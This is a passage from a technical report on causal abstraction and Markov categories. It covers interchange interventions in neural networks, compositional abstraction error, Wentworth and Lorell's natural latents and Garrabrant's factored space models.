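Lorenz and Tull simplify the definition further for Markov diagrams. If a translation sends inputs to inputs, outputs to outputs, and variables with mechanisms to variables with mechanisms, it is enough to check that the square holds for each mechanism and that translating the diagram of the whole high-level model gives a proper network diagram, in which no low-level box appears twice. The two models then agree under all interventions.

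In the voting example, this means checking the six squares and one diagram with 102 boxes: 99 for the votes, two for the advertisements and one for the count. Each box appears once, so the abstraction passes. The radiator example fails because e appears twice.

Lorenz and Tull find it perhaps surprising that a potentially broad class of causal abstractions can be defined without mentioning interventions, whereas Beckers and Halpern's definitions had taken progressively more account of them. This is less surprising given that interventions are still implicit in the mechanisms. In the vitamin model, the kernel for B gives the probability of being well for every way someone could set A and U. Surgery removes some boxes and leaves the others as they were, so if the boxes match one by one, what remains after surgery also matches.

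Lorenz and Tull note that the main examples in Beckers and Halpern's paper belong to this class, but leave open whether every useful constructive abstraction does, or should. Judging from the bank transfer example, the answer seems to depend on how people draw the coarse graph. Totals that stay constant while their parts change are common in accounting and physics, and a model may need to include both the total and whatever changes the parts.

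Adding an arrow from the transfer to the total solves the technical problem. The new mechanism returns 150 for every value of its input X, and it translates into the two boxes for the balances. The grouping is then extra-simple. But the graph no longer shows that transfers leave the total unchanged, which was probably the coarse model's most useful feature. That information is now only in the kernel, where d-separation and the do-calculus can't use it.

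## Distributed and approximate abstraction

Constructive abstraction gives each high-level variable its own low-level variables and requires the square to commute exactly. A neural network passes numbers, called activations, through layers of units called neurons, and each layer is a function of the one before. This makes the network a deterministic causal model in which every mechanism is known and anyone can set any variable. But neural networks rarely meet either condition of constructive abstraction. A concept such as "these two items match" often has no neuron of its own, and a readable algorithm seldom predicts everything a network does.

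### Swapping values between runs

Even when a concept has its own neurons, nobody can test every value they might take. In 2021 Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed testing only values the network itself produces. In an interchange intervention, we run the network on two inputs, copy the chosen activations from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. We then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

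One of the standard tests has four items. Let p record whether the first two match and q whether the last two match. The correct answer is "yes" if p = q. Suppose the algorithm computes p and q separately and then compares them:

```
                                 p    q    answer
 first run                       1    0    no
 second run                      0    1    no
 first run, p from the second    0    0    yes
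```

If the chosen neurons hold p, copying their values from one input's run to the other's should make the network output "yes", although it outputs "no" for both original inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

Lorenz and Tull define interchange abstraction by requiring agreement on all such swaps. They show that this is constructive abstraction restricted to values that the low-level model produces from its inputs. Interchange abstraction therefore does not constrain activations that no input produces.

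### Concepts that share neurons

Suppose two neurons have activations h₁ and h₂, and the concepts of interest are u = h₁ + h₂ and v = h₁ − h₂. With activations (3, 1), u is 4 and v is 2. To set u to 10 and leave v at 2, we have to change both activations, to (6, 4), because changing only one neuron always changes both concepts.

Lorenz and Tull's iso-constructive abstraction handles this by changing coordinates first and abstracting afterwards:

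```
 h₁, h₂ ─────ρ─────▶ u, v ─────τ─────▶ high-level variables
```

The map ρ must be deterministic and invertible, and τ belongs to an ordinary constructive abstraction. An intervention on u applies ρ, replaces u, and then applies the inverse of ρ.

The new coordinates must also form a causal model without cycles, and ρ must not mix inputs with other variables. Suppose one mechanism sets X to c and another makes Y copy X. If we replace X and Y with s = X + Y and d = X − Y, running both mechanisms once gives a new s of c + X, which is c + (s + d)/2. This makes s depend on itself, so the definition rules out this change of coordinates. Mixing neurons within a single layer does not create a cycle, because each layer depends only on the previous one.

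Englberger and Dhami put the flexibility into the functor instead. In their main definition, a joint state of two variables is simply a pair of states, so intervening on both means intervening on each. For u and v, the pairs correspond one-to-one to the activations without being identical to them, and a slightly looser kind of functor allows this. They also consider three concepts stored in two dimensions, for which they use a lax functor. This requires only a map from the separate concepts to their joint state, and the map need not be invertible. For example:

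```
 concepts (a, b, c)   ──▶   activations (a + c, b + c)

 (1, 1, 0)            ──▶   (1, 1)
 (0, 0, 1)            ──▶   (1, 1)
```

Interpretability researchers call this superposition. One of their tools, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites the activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Englberger and Dhami describe its goal as finding a natural transformation from the network's lax functor to a functor in which every concept has its own variable.

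This description is suggestive, but the example doesn't quite fit the definition. In a Markov category we can discard a and b, and the rules for lax functors then require that we can recover c from the activations. But the activations (1, 1) are consistent with both c = 0 and c = 1. Sparsity helps because if only one concept is ever active at a time, (1, 1) must mean c = 1. However, sparsity is a fact about which combinations occur, and the functor doesn't include that information. A map in the opposite direction, which reads three linked values from two activations, would avoid the problem, but then we couldn't set the three values independently.

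### Strong abstractions without separate groups

Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, apart from minor technical exceptions, every strong abstraction is constructive. An abstraction is strong if every high-level intervention has a low-level counterpart. Englberger and Dhami offer concepts that share neurons as counterexamples.

They don't seem to qualify under the original definition, in which a low-level intervention sets individual variables. Setting h₁ to 3 forces u + v = 6, and no setting of the neurons fixes u while leaving v free. The intervention "set u to 10" therefore has no low-level counterpart, so the abstraction isn't strong. The example with three concepts has a more basic problem. Every combination of high-level values must describe some low-level state, but linear readings of two activations can't produce every combination of three numbers.

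Lorenz and Tull allow more general low-level interventions, including the one that sets u. In their wider sense of "strong", every iso-constructive abstraction is strong, whether or not the concepts have separate neurons. They say that the conjecture relies on restricting low-level interventions to individual variables, and that in their own set-up this restriction is equivalent to having separate groups. They don't claim to have settled the original conjecture, because the two set-ups differ in other ways.

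Wentworth's example of two signals and a switch appears to conflict with that remark. Fixing the switch in its first position and setting the first slot to some value gives signal A that value, while signal B still arrives normally in the second slot. Similar settings produce every other high-level intervention, yet the two signals can't have separate groups. The remark probably needs a further condition, and Wentworth's example still looks like the better candidate for a counterexample.

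### When every algorithm fits

The freedom to change coordinates has a price. Suppose a network has merely memorised the answers to the matching task, with one hidden state for each combination of p and q:

```
 p   q   hidden state   answer   first labelling   second labelling
                                     (p, q)          (p = q?, q)
 1   1        A          yes         (1, 1)            (1, 1)
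 1   0        B          no          (1, 0)            (0, 0)
 0   1        C          no          (0, 1)            (0, 1)
 0   0        D          yes         (0, 0)            (1, 0)
```

Both labellings are invertible. Under the first, replacing the first coordinate of a run in state B with that of state C gives (0, 0), which is state D, and the answer becomes "yes", as it would if the network stored p and compared it with q afterwards. Under the second, the same network appears to have already done the comparison and stored the result. Both algorithms are iso-constructive abstractions of the table, and both pass the mechanism-level test from the previous section once we change coordinates, so the table gives no reason to prefer either.

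Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a much more general result. They allow any invertible map on each layer's activations and test the interventions that inputs can produce. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, given five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all inputs.
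- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

They show that a randomly initialised transformer, the usual architecture for language models, satisfies the second assumption with probability 1 if its weights and activations are exact real numbers. The third assumption can fail in theory when the vocabulary is very large.

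The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one, starting with a small network that solved the matching task with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, the accuracy on swaps fell substantially in the third layer, which earlier researchers could take as evidence about where the network stores p and q. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared. On an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map still reached over 80% accuracy.

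They then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In each sentence of the task, two people are introduced and one gives the other something, and the model has to name the recipient. The algorithm stores the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned the task, yet a non-linear map matched untrained models of every size perfectly to the algorithm. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage of training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task.

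Two of their findings are counterevidence. One algorithm for the matching task copies the first item and does everything else in one step. The theorem covers this algorithm too, but its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the non-linear map was too small. The map for the language models also failed when the people in the test sentences had names that did not occur in training. A map that works only for familiar names has probably memorised something about them, so it is sensible to also require that a map work on new cases. That requirement concerns learning, though, and none of the definitions of abstraction includes it.

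The categorical definitions don't restrict the maps enough to answer the objection. Lorenz and Tull require ρ to be deterministic and invertible and to avoid cycles, and an arbitrarily complicated relabelling of one layer meets all three conditions. Englberger and Dhami require summaries to be deterministic, but deterministic summaries can still be complex. Going back to groups of individual neurons would block the relabelling, but it would also exclude u and v.

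Linearity has to be imposed on ρ separately, because a category whose only invertible arrows are linear would exclude the network's own mechanisms, which are non-linear. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to think the network stores the relevant concepts linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. The linear maps' accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, which inclined them to trust linear maps, but they couldn't turn this intuition into an argument. A similar problem arises later in this report with trivial models of agents.

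### Errors that add up

If a square nearly commutes, we need to know how near, and what happens when we stack one approximate abstraction on another. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, answer both questions for finite models without cycles. Their abstraction has a function that measures high-level variables and a kernel that says how people carry out each high-level intervention:

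```
 high-level setting ──── high-level model ────▶ high-level outcome
         │                                              ▲
     carry out                                       measure
         ▼                                              │
 low-level setting ───── low-level model ─────▶ low-level outcome
```

The error is the largest distance, over all high-level interventions, between the direct route along the top and the route through the low-level model.

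To define it, they enrich FinStoch by defining a distance on each set of kernels with the same inputs and outputs. The distance from f to h must be at most the distance from f to g plus the distance from g to h (the triangle inequality), and running the same process before or after two kernels must never move them further apart. The error of two stacked abstractions is then at most the sum of their separate errors. Replacing the coarsest model with the middle one adds at most the second abstraction's error. Replacing the middle model with the detailed one adds at most the first abstraction's error, because the extra steps of carrying out and measuring can't increase that error.

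For a two-valued outcome, the difference in probability is a suitable distance. Suppose B = 1 has probability 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 when A is 0, 1, 2 and 3. A middle model groups the values of A as {0,1} and {2,3} and predicts 0.3 and 0.7. The coarsest model has a single value for A and predicts 0.55. People who set A to {0,1} choose 0 three times out of four, and people who use the coarsest model choose either group equally often:

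```
                            prediction   result below   error
 middle vs detailed           0.30          0.25        0.05
 coarsest vs middle           0.55          0.50        0.05
 coarsest vs detailed         0.55          0.475       0.075
```

The combined error, 0.075, is below the bound of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 because only half of the coarsest interventions go through the group {0,1}, where the middle model is wrong.

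An error of 0 is a weaker condition than an exact square, since the prediction of 0.3 would have an error of 0 if people chose 0 and 1 equally often. The error depends on how people carry out interventions, which modellers have to state explicitly. Rischel and Weichwald regard this requirement as an advantage.

Not every measure of error adds up in this way. In their main example, two air conditioners affect a temperature reading. One simplification removes the influence of the second machine, and a further one removes the influence of the first. With both machines on their highest setting, the errors are:

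| Measure | First step | Second step | Sum | Both steps together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.52 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Kullback–Leibler divergence is a common measure of how badly one distribution predicts another, but it violates the triangle inequality. Two successive abstractions can therefore each have a small divergence while the overall divergence is large. In an example from Rischel and Weichwald's paper, the detailed model gives a 39% chance of a reading above 1, and the final model gives about 1%. (The paper prints 0.01%, but its formulas give about 1.2%.) Rischel and Weichwald prove that there is no limit to how far the overall divergence can exceed the sum of the divergences at each step.

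They use the Jensen–Shannon distance instead. If a fair coin decides which of two distributions a value is drawn from, the distance is the square root of the information, in bits, that the value gives about the coin flip. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The distance also has an experimental meaning, since an observer could see an outcome and bet on whether it came from the model or the real system. If a detailed model is within 0.1 of reality and a coarse model is within 0.2 of the detailed one, we know without repeating the experiments that the coarse model is within 0.3 of reality.

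Paolo Perrone's *Markov Categories and Entropy* (2022) uses enrichment to define entropy. It puts a divergence on the kernels of a Markov category and defines entropy as the divergence between the two sides of the copying test for determinism. For the garden's soil on a sunny day, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sides is 0.8 log₂(0.8/0.64) + 0.2 log₂(0.2/0.04), or about 0.72 bits, which equals the Shannon entropy of the soil. When processes run in sequence, the divergence between the composites must be at most the sum of the divergences between their parts. Perrone doesn't require the triangle inequality, however, so a divergence that works well for entropy can fail for stacked abstractions.

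For deterministic systems, the Jensen–Shannon distance between any two different predictions is 1, so an error of one degree counts as much as an error of twenty. The definition also takes the worst case, so a network with 99% interchange accuracy can have the maximum error because it disagrees with the algorithm on 1% of swaps.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern had earlier proposed a measure of error based on distances between outcomes. Rischel and Weichwald object that this requires people to choose the high-level variables, and decide how important these newly invented variables are, before they can assess the abstraction. They acknowledge that such distances can also give additive errors, provided no process in the category moves outcomes further apart.

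Lorenz and Tull leave approximate abstractions to future work. For the mechanism-level kind, Rischel and Weichwald's reasoning suggests a bound. If each high-level mechanism's square is off by at most ε, replacing the mechanisms one at a time shows that the error under any intervention is at most ε times the number of mechanisms. For the six squares of the voting model, the bound would be 6ε. Lorenz and Tull also leave open the question of models with cycles, which people use for systems that settle into an equilibrium.

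### Learning the summary from data

All of this assumes someone has proposed a summary to test. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (2024) studies models in which every effect is a weighted sum of its causes. It proves a necessary and sufficient condition on the weights for one such model to abstract another. Total cholesterol does not meet this condition, because LDL and HDL have equal weights in the total but opposite effects on risk. The paper also introduces Abs-LiNGAM, which uses a small sample of paired low-level and high-level data to speed up the search for a large model's causal graph.

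In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025), Gabriele D'Acunto and co-authors try to learn summaries without data from interventions. They instead require a way to fill in low-level details from a high-level value so that summarising those details returns the original value. For linear summaries, they can ensure this by searching only among matrices whose columns are perpendicular to each other and have length 1. These matrices form a curved space called the Stiefel manifold, for which efficient search methods exist.

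The condition makes learning manageable, but it can't replace a test of interventions. Total cholesterol, for example, meets the condition because a total of t can be split into t/2 of LDL and t/2 of HDL, which add back up to t. Matching the observed distributions as well wouldn't remove the need for that test, since they don't determine the effects of interventions.

In further work from 2025 and 2026, D'Acunto, Paolo Di Lorenzo and Sergio Barbarossa move from pairs of models to networks of them. They use sheaves, which are mathematical structures for checking whether local pieces of information fit together. Lorenz and Tull note that this work also treats abstractions as natural transformations, but with a different functor for each causal model and a different notion of abstraction. How the two approaches relate is still an open question.

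## Natural latents and factored spaces

The definitions of abstraction in the last three sections compare two existing models. Some researchers in agent foundations first ask which summaries of the world we should expect different minds to share. W. V. O. Quine popularised the worry behind this question, that two models can make identical predictions and still have completely different internal structure. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that concepts seem to converge anyway. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down its possible meanings before they heard it. Separately trained neural networks also seem to develop similar internal representations.

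To find out what would guarantee such convergence, they imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the observables with their own hidden variables, or latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

### Mediation and redundancy

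The answer depends on two properties of a latent Λ:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so Λ accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

A latent with both properties is a natural latent. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observables are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either chunk. Once we know the temperature, the state of one chunk gives almost no further information about the other, because the molecules move chaotically.

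Both properties hold only approximately here, so we measure an error for each. The mediation error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true joint distribution and the one in which X₁ and X₂ are exactly independent given Λ. The redundancy error is the larger of the conditional entropies H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), which measure the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observable. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether a low conditional entropy means that some function of the observable usually equals Λ. This is true for variables with finitely many values, because the best guess of Λ from the observable is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits.

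Suppose a fair bit is copied into two records, each of which is independently wrong 1% of the time. Compare this with a coin that is equally likely to be one of two kinds, landing heads either 75% or 25% of the time, and that someone flips twice. The latents are the original bit and the kind of coin:

```
                            bit in two records    coin flipped twice
 mediation error                  0                     0
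 H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂)            0.08 bits             0.81 bits
```

Both latents mediate perfectly, but only the bit is close to redundant. One flip removes less than a fifth of the uncertainty about the coin. The two examples have the same causal graph and the same formulas, but the error rate is 1% in one and 25% in the other.

### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Λ is redundant, then M determines Λ. Intuitively, both observables contain Λ, and anything they share has to go through M. In the approximate version,

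```
 H(Λ | M)  ≤  ε_med + 2 ε_red
```

where ε_med is M's mediation error and ε_red is Λ's redundancy error. For the two records, any exact mediator leaves at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the original bit. For the coin, the bound is 1.62 bits, which is useless because the kind of coin is only one bit to begin with.

A natural latent is therefore a function of every mediator, and two natural latents for the same observables always determine each other. If Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, hers is guaranteed to be a function of his. Conversely, if Alice has this guarantee for every mediator Bob might use, her latent must be redundant. Bob could use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two, so Alice's latent must be a function of each one separately. Among latents that mediate, the natural ones are therefore exactly those that Alice can always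 translate.

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000, with every bias equally likely at the start. The latent is the median of the first batch, which records whether heads or tails came up more often. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this median, nearly all from coins that are close to fair. The theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. A direct estimate gives about 0.04, so the bound is loose but still informative.

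These conditions rank a useful summary above an empty one, which the commuting squares of causal abstraction couldn't do. A constant satisfies the redundancy condition, but it mediates only if the observables are independent. A full description of X₁ mediates, but it usually can't be recovered from X₂. If a natural latent exists, it is unique up to relabelling.

Often no exact natural latent exists. It requires some function of X₁ that always equals a function of X₂, and the observables must be independent given its value. The two records have no exact natural latent because every combination of values can occur, so only constant functions always agree. Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂, and the bounds depend on how they divide it. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, treating each roll as a separate observable gives poor bounds, while using two batches of 500 gives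 much better ones.

The guarantee also applies only if Bob's latent mediates. Wentworth and Lorell suggest why real minds might favor natural latents. A mind with limited bandwidth has reason to keep the smallest mediator, and one that can't trust any single input has reason to track what many inputs agree on. This is a plausible intuition about learning, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### The exact case in any Markov category

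The exact theorem needs very little probability. The following argument isn't in Wentworth and Lorell's paper, though it runs parallel to their proof. Mediation supplies boxes a and b that produce the observables separately from M, and f₁ and f₂ read Λ from each observable:

```
             ┌────────────────────────── M
 [ φ ]── M ──●──[ a ]── X₁ ──[ f₁ ]───── Λ
             └──[ b ]── X₂ ──[ f₂ ]───── Λ
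```

By redundancy, the two readings always agree, so copying the first reading gives the same joint distribution:

```
             ┌────────────────────────── M
 [ φ ]── M ──●                      ┌─── Λ
             └──[ a ]── X₁ ──[ f₁ ]─●
                                    └─── Λ
```

Discarding the upper Λ in both diagrams shows that f₂∘b and f₁∘a are the same process, except perhaps on values of M that never occur. Call this process h. The two diagrams then give

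```
        ┌──[ h ]── Λ                      ┌── Λ
 M ─────●                =    M ──[ h ]───●
        └──[ h ]── Λ                      └── Λ
```

This is the copying test for determinism from the first section. Λ is independent of itself given M, which is possible only if M fixes the value of Λ. Wentworth and Lorell already use this idea when they write "M determines Λ" as the Bayes net Λ ← M → Λ.

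The argument uses only copying and discarding, so it holds in every Markov category. The converse also needs a conditional, because treating X₁ as a mediator requires a process that produces X₂ from X₁. The translation therefore separates the assumptions behind the two halves of the theorem. It also shows a gap on arbitrary measurable spaces, where a process can pass the copying test without being given by a function. Bob's latent might then "determine" Alice's even though she can't compute hers from his.

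*An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (2023) counts this sort of generality as an advantage of diagrams beyond their value for teaching, but it yields little here. In Rel+, mediation means that once M is fixed, every possible value of X₁ can occur with every possible value of X₂. If f₁ and f₂ agree on all these pairs, they can return only one value, which is easy to see without a diagram. Rel+ also treats a record that is wrong 1% of the time like one that is wrong half the time, so the bit doesn't count as natural there. Wentworth and Lorell say that the interesting natural latents are usually approximate, and the exact argument doesn't cover those.

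### An algebra of Bayes nets

The proofs in *Natural Latents* use graphical rules from an earlier forum post, *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2023; "johnswentworth" is Wentworth's username). The post takes a joint distribution as given and uses each graph to state that the distribution factorises along it. The rules derive new graphs from old ones.

The most useful is the Frankenstein rule. Suppose a distribution fits two graphs, and we can list the variables in an order in which no arrow of either graph points backwards. For each variable, we may then take the incoming arrows from whichever graph we like:

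```
 graph 1               graph 2               combined

 B ◀── A ──▶ C         A ──▶ C ◀── B         A ──▶ C      B
```

In the combined graph, B has no incoming arrows, as in graph 2, and C has the same incoming arrow as in graph 1. This graph shows that B is independent of A and C together, which neither original graph does.

Reviewing the post about a year later, Vanessa Kosoy asked whether there was "a category-theoretic story behind the rules". Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel replied that a Bayes net is supposedly just a functor. Kosoy agreed but asked whether some equations between string diagrams imply the others in an arbitrary Markov category. The question at least makes sense, because Fritz and Liang note that the definition of compatibility with a causal diagram for ordinary kernels also applies to processes in any Markov category.

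A user called Lorxus, who had spent a summer on this, answered in the same thread. Lorxus had derived the joint independence rule from string diagrams and thought that most of the other rules made good sense categorically. The Frankenstein rule and the stitching rule, which joins two graphs along shared variables, looked "a lot more like colimits" (a general way of gluing objects together), and Lorxus expected to have to add them by hand. Kosoy wasn't sure what this meant, and distinguished how hard it is to compute whether some Bayes nets imply another from whether fewer rules hold in a general Markov category. No finished version of Lorxus's work seems to have appeared.

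The exact Frankenstein rule still holds, by a short argument that isn't in the thread. We put the variables in the shared order and discard everything after the i-th one. Under either graph, this removes the boxes for the discarded variables and leaves the distribution of the earlier variables, with that graph's box for variable i attached. Both boxes give the same result when attached to that distribution, so we can use either. Building up the distribution this way, with a free choice of box at each step, gives the combined graph.

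The definitions also settle two of the other rules:

| Rule | Exact version | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Joint independence | If each variable is independent of all the others together, they are all mutually independent | Any Markov category |
| Frankenstein | Each variable can take its incoming arrows from either graph | Any Markov category |
| Re-rooting | A chain of variables can start from any of its members | Markov categories with conditionals |
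| Stitching | Two graphs can be joined if their shared variables separate the rest | Unclear, since the existing proof divides by a probability |

The re-rooting rule also limits the whole algebra. It treats A → B → C and A ← B ← C as interchangeable, which is right for observations but, as Wentworth and Lorell note, wrong for interventions. Natural latents have the same limit because they summarise what one part of the world reveals about another, and a variable could do this well even if no one could set its value.

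String diagrams might also have prevented a mistake. The original post let people reorder any fully connected group of variables, as long as this created no cycles. Applying the rule to sky and soil turns season → sky → soil into season → sky ← soil, which would make the soil independent of the season. Wentworth and Lorell later marked the rule as wrong unless the group has no incoming arrows. In a string diagram, reversing the arrow from sky to soil requires a Bayesian inversion, which depends on how likely each sky is, and so on the season. The reversed boxes therefore need an extra input wire for the season, and it would be easy to notice if that wire were missing.

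### Why the error bounds need more than equations

An equation between diagrams either holds or fails, so we need a distance or divergence on kernels to say that a distribution nearly fits a graph. The previous section used such measures to enrich categories. We also need to know how each proof step affects the error, and different steps need different measures.

The approximate Frankenstein rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence of a distribution from a graph is a sum of one term for each variable, so if the distribution fits the two graphs with errors ε₁ and ε₂, it fits the combined graph with error at most ε₁ + ε₂. This property is special to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence lacks it.

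Two large batches of coin flips give nearly the same information about the coin's exact bias, although neither determines it exactly. The bias is a stochastic natural latent, for which redundancy means only that Λ ⊥ X₂ | X₁ and Λ ⊥ X₁ | X₂. One can try to improve such a latent by resampling it, which means replacing Λ with a fresh draw from P(Λ|X₁). In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that resampling keeps the Kullback–Leibler errors small. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found counterexamples, and *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports that the error from resampling can grow without limit.

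Lorell (2025) proved in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that the result does hold for the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each new error is at most five times the sum of the old ones. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, as does the earlier bound for stacked abstractions. Lorell was unsure whether to switch everything to this divergence. A category theorist who wanted to enrich a Markov category for natural latents would face the same choice, and the axioms of Markov categories don't help with it.

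The failed step also invalidated the proof of a larger theorem. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, from August 2025, was meant to show that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does one that the observables determine. The exact case is easy. If both redundancy conditions hold, an observer assigns the same probabilities to Λ after seeing either observable, and those probabilities themselves form a natural latent. Nearly all the difficulty was in the approximate case, because equations between diagrams leave out the error. In August 2026 Lorell obtained a computer-checked proof of that case with the help of language models. It allows the total error to grow by a factor of up to 1,771. Others have since brought this bound below 100, and numerical tests suggest that the true factor is about 2.

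### Factored spaces

Natural latents connect two observables through a summary. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, want to put a summary and the details it summarises into the same causal model, which graphs do badly. Take the two coins X and Y again, with Z = X xor Y, and let R be a friend's unreliable report of Z:

```
 X ──▶ Z ◀── Y
       │
       ▼
       R
```

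R is independent of the coins given Z. It is also independent of Z given both coins, because the coins determine Z. The graph implies only the first independence, since an arrow joins Z and R, and no set of other variables can d-separate two nodes joined by an arrow.

No other graph does better, because if R is d-separated from (X,Y) by Z, and from Z by (X,Y), then R must be d-separated from all three with nothing given. This "intersection" rule holds for probability when every combination of values can occur, but not when some variables are functions of others. The same problem arises in Garrabrant and colleagues' own example of a list of numbers, their average and a noisy reading of the average, and in any model that contains both the molecules of a gas and its temperature.

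A factored space model starts from independent sources of randomness, called factors. For the coins, these are X, Y and E, where E is 1 if the friend makes a mistake. The sample space is the set of all eight combinations. Every function on this space counts as a variable, at whatever level of description. Without conditioning, a variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it:

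```
 variable            history
 X                   {X}
 Y                   {Y}
 Z = X xor Y         {X, Y}
 R = Z xor E         {X, Y, E}
```

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories don't overlap. X and Y are, while X and Z are not. The statistical independence of X and Z doesn't count, because it depends on Y being fair. (The paper illustrates this by making X slightly unfair, but that alone would leave X and Z independent.)

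Conditioning takes more care because an observation can link factors, as learning Z links the two coins. The definition therefore requires that the observed event not link factors inside a history to factors outside it. Given Z = 0, X and Y both have the history {X, Y}, so they are structurally dependent, as the collider in the graph also suggests. R has the history {E}, so it is structurally independent of the coins. Given the values of both coins, Z can't vary, so its history is empty and it is structurally independent of R, which is the fact that the graph couldn't express.

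Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are conditionally independent given the third in every distribution that makes the factors independent. In fact, a conditional independence is structural if it survives all sufficiently small changes to the factors' probabilities. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) proved an earlier version of the equivalence in order to infer from independences which variables come before others. In a factored space, Z comes before R because Z's history is part of R's.

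The classical theorem about d-separation follows as a special case. To turn a causal graph into a factored space, introduce one factor for each variable and each combination of its parents' values. For sky and soil, there are three factors: the sky, what the soil would be if it were sunny, and what it would be if it were rainy. The construction treats the two possible soils as independent, which is a counterfactual assumption that isn't in the graph. In the treatment example from the section on queries, this assumption would rule out the model in which treatment makes no difference to anyone, because in that model the outcomes with and without treatment are always the same. One could model that case with a single factor for U, but we couldn't know to do so from the graph of treatment and recovery alone.

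A distribution also doesn't determine its factors. A space with only one factor fits any distribution, but no two non-constant variables in it are structurally independent. If X and Y are independent fair coin flips and Z records whether they match, the factors could be (X,Y), (X,Z) or (Y,Z). If Y is biased, X and Z are dependent, so (X,Z) is no longer possible.

Causal abstraction uses two models and a map between them, and Garrabrant and colleagues suspect that this is because a single graph can't contain variables from both levels. A factored space can, but every function on it counts equally as a variable. Total cholesterol is as valid a variable as LDL, and its history includes all the factors behind LDL and HDL. The theorem concerns independence, not interventions, so it doesn't show that setting total cholesterol has no definite effect.

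No categorical account of factored spaces seems to exist, though part of one is easy to supply. A factored space is a string diagram with one inputless box for each factor, followed by functions. If two variables have disjoint histories and we discard everything else, the diagram splits into two pieces, so the variables are independent in any Markov category. Fritz and Klingler's cutting test uses the same reasoning. The converse is less obvious because it concerns all possible distributions on the factors. The strong form of the theorem uses the fact that a polynomial that is zero on a small region is zero everywhere, and polynomials in the factors' probabilities have no counterpart in Rel+.

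Factored spaces also constrain exact natural latents. If X₁ and X₂ both determine Λ, Λ's history can contain only factors that they share. But a shared factor doesn't guarantee that a non-constant Λ exists. The two noisy records share the original bit as a factor, since each is that bit xor its own error, yet no non-constant function of one always equals a function of the other. Histories are the same whether the errors occur 1% or 25% of the time, so a factored space, like a string diagram, can't distinguish the nearly natural bit from the poorly recorded coin.

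## When a physical system can be read as a Bayesian reasoner

The argument about natural latents assumed that Alice and Bob have beliefs. For a thermostat or a bacterium, we first have to specify which physical states correspond to which beliefs, and what would make that assignment wrong. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when an observer who knows only how a system's state changes can say that the system holds and updates beliefs.

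### The consistency equation

The machine has a set of states, a set of inputs, and a kernel γ that gives the next state from the present state and the input. The observer adds a set of hypotheses about the world, a model φ that gives the probability of each input under each hypothesis, and an interpretation map ψ that assigns each state a probability distribution over the hypotheses. This distribution is the belief the observer ascribes to the machine in that state. Neither the hypotheses nor the model has to match anything outside the machine.

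The reading is consistent if the belief assigned to the next state is always the Bayesian posterior of the belief assigned to the present state. For a deterministic machine, this means

```
             ┌───────────────── hypothesis
 y ──[ ψ ]───●
             └──[ φ ]────────── input

                    =

     ┌─────────────────────[ γ ]──[ ψ ]── hypothesis
 y ──●                  ┌────┘
     └───[ ψ ]──[ φ ]───●──────────────── input
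```

In the upper diagram, we draw a hypothesis from the machine's belief and then an input from the hypothesis. In the lower one, we draw the input that the belief predicts, feed it to the machine, and draw a hypothesis from the belief assigned to the new state. For finite sets, including the case where γ is random, the condition is

```
 ψ(x|y) · φ(s|x)  =  P(s|y) · ψ(x|y′)
```

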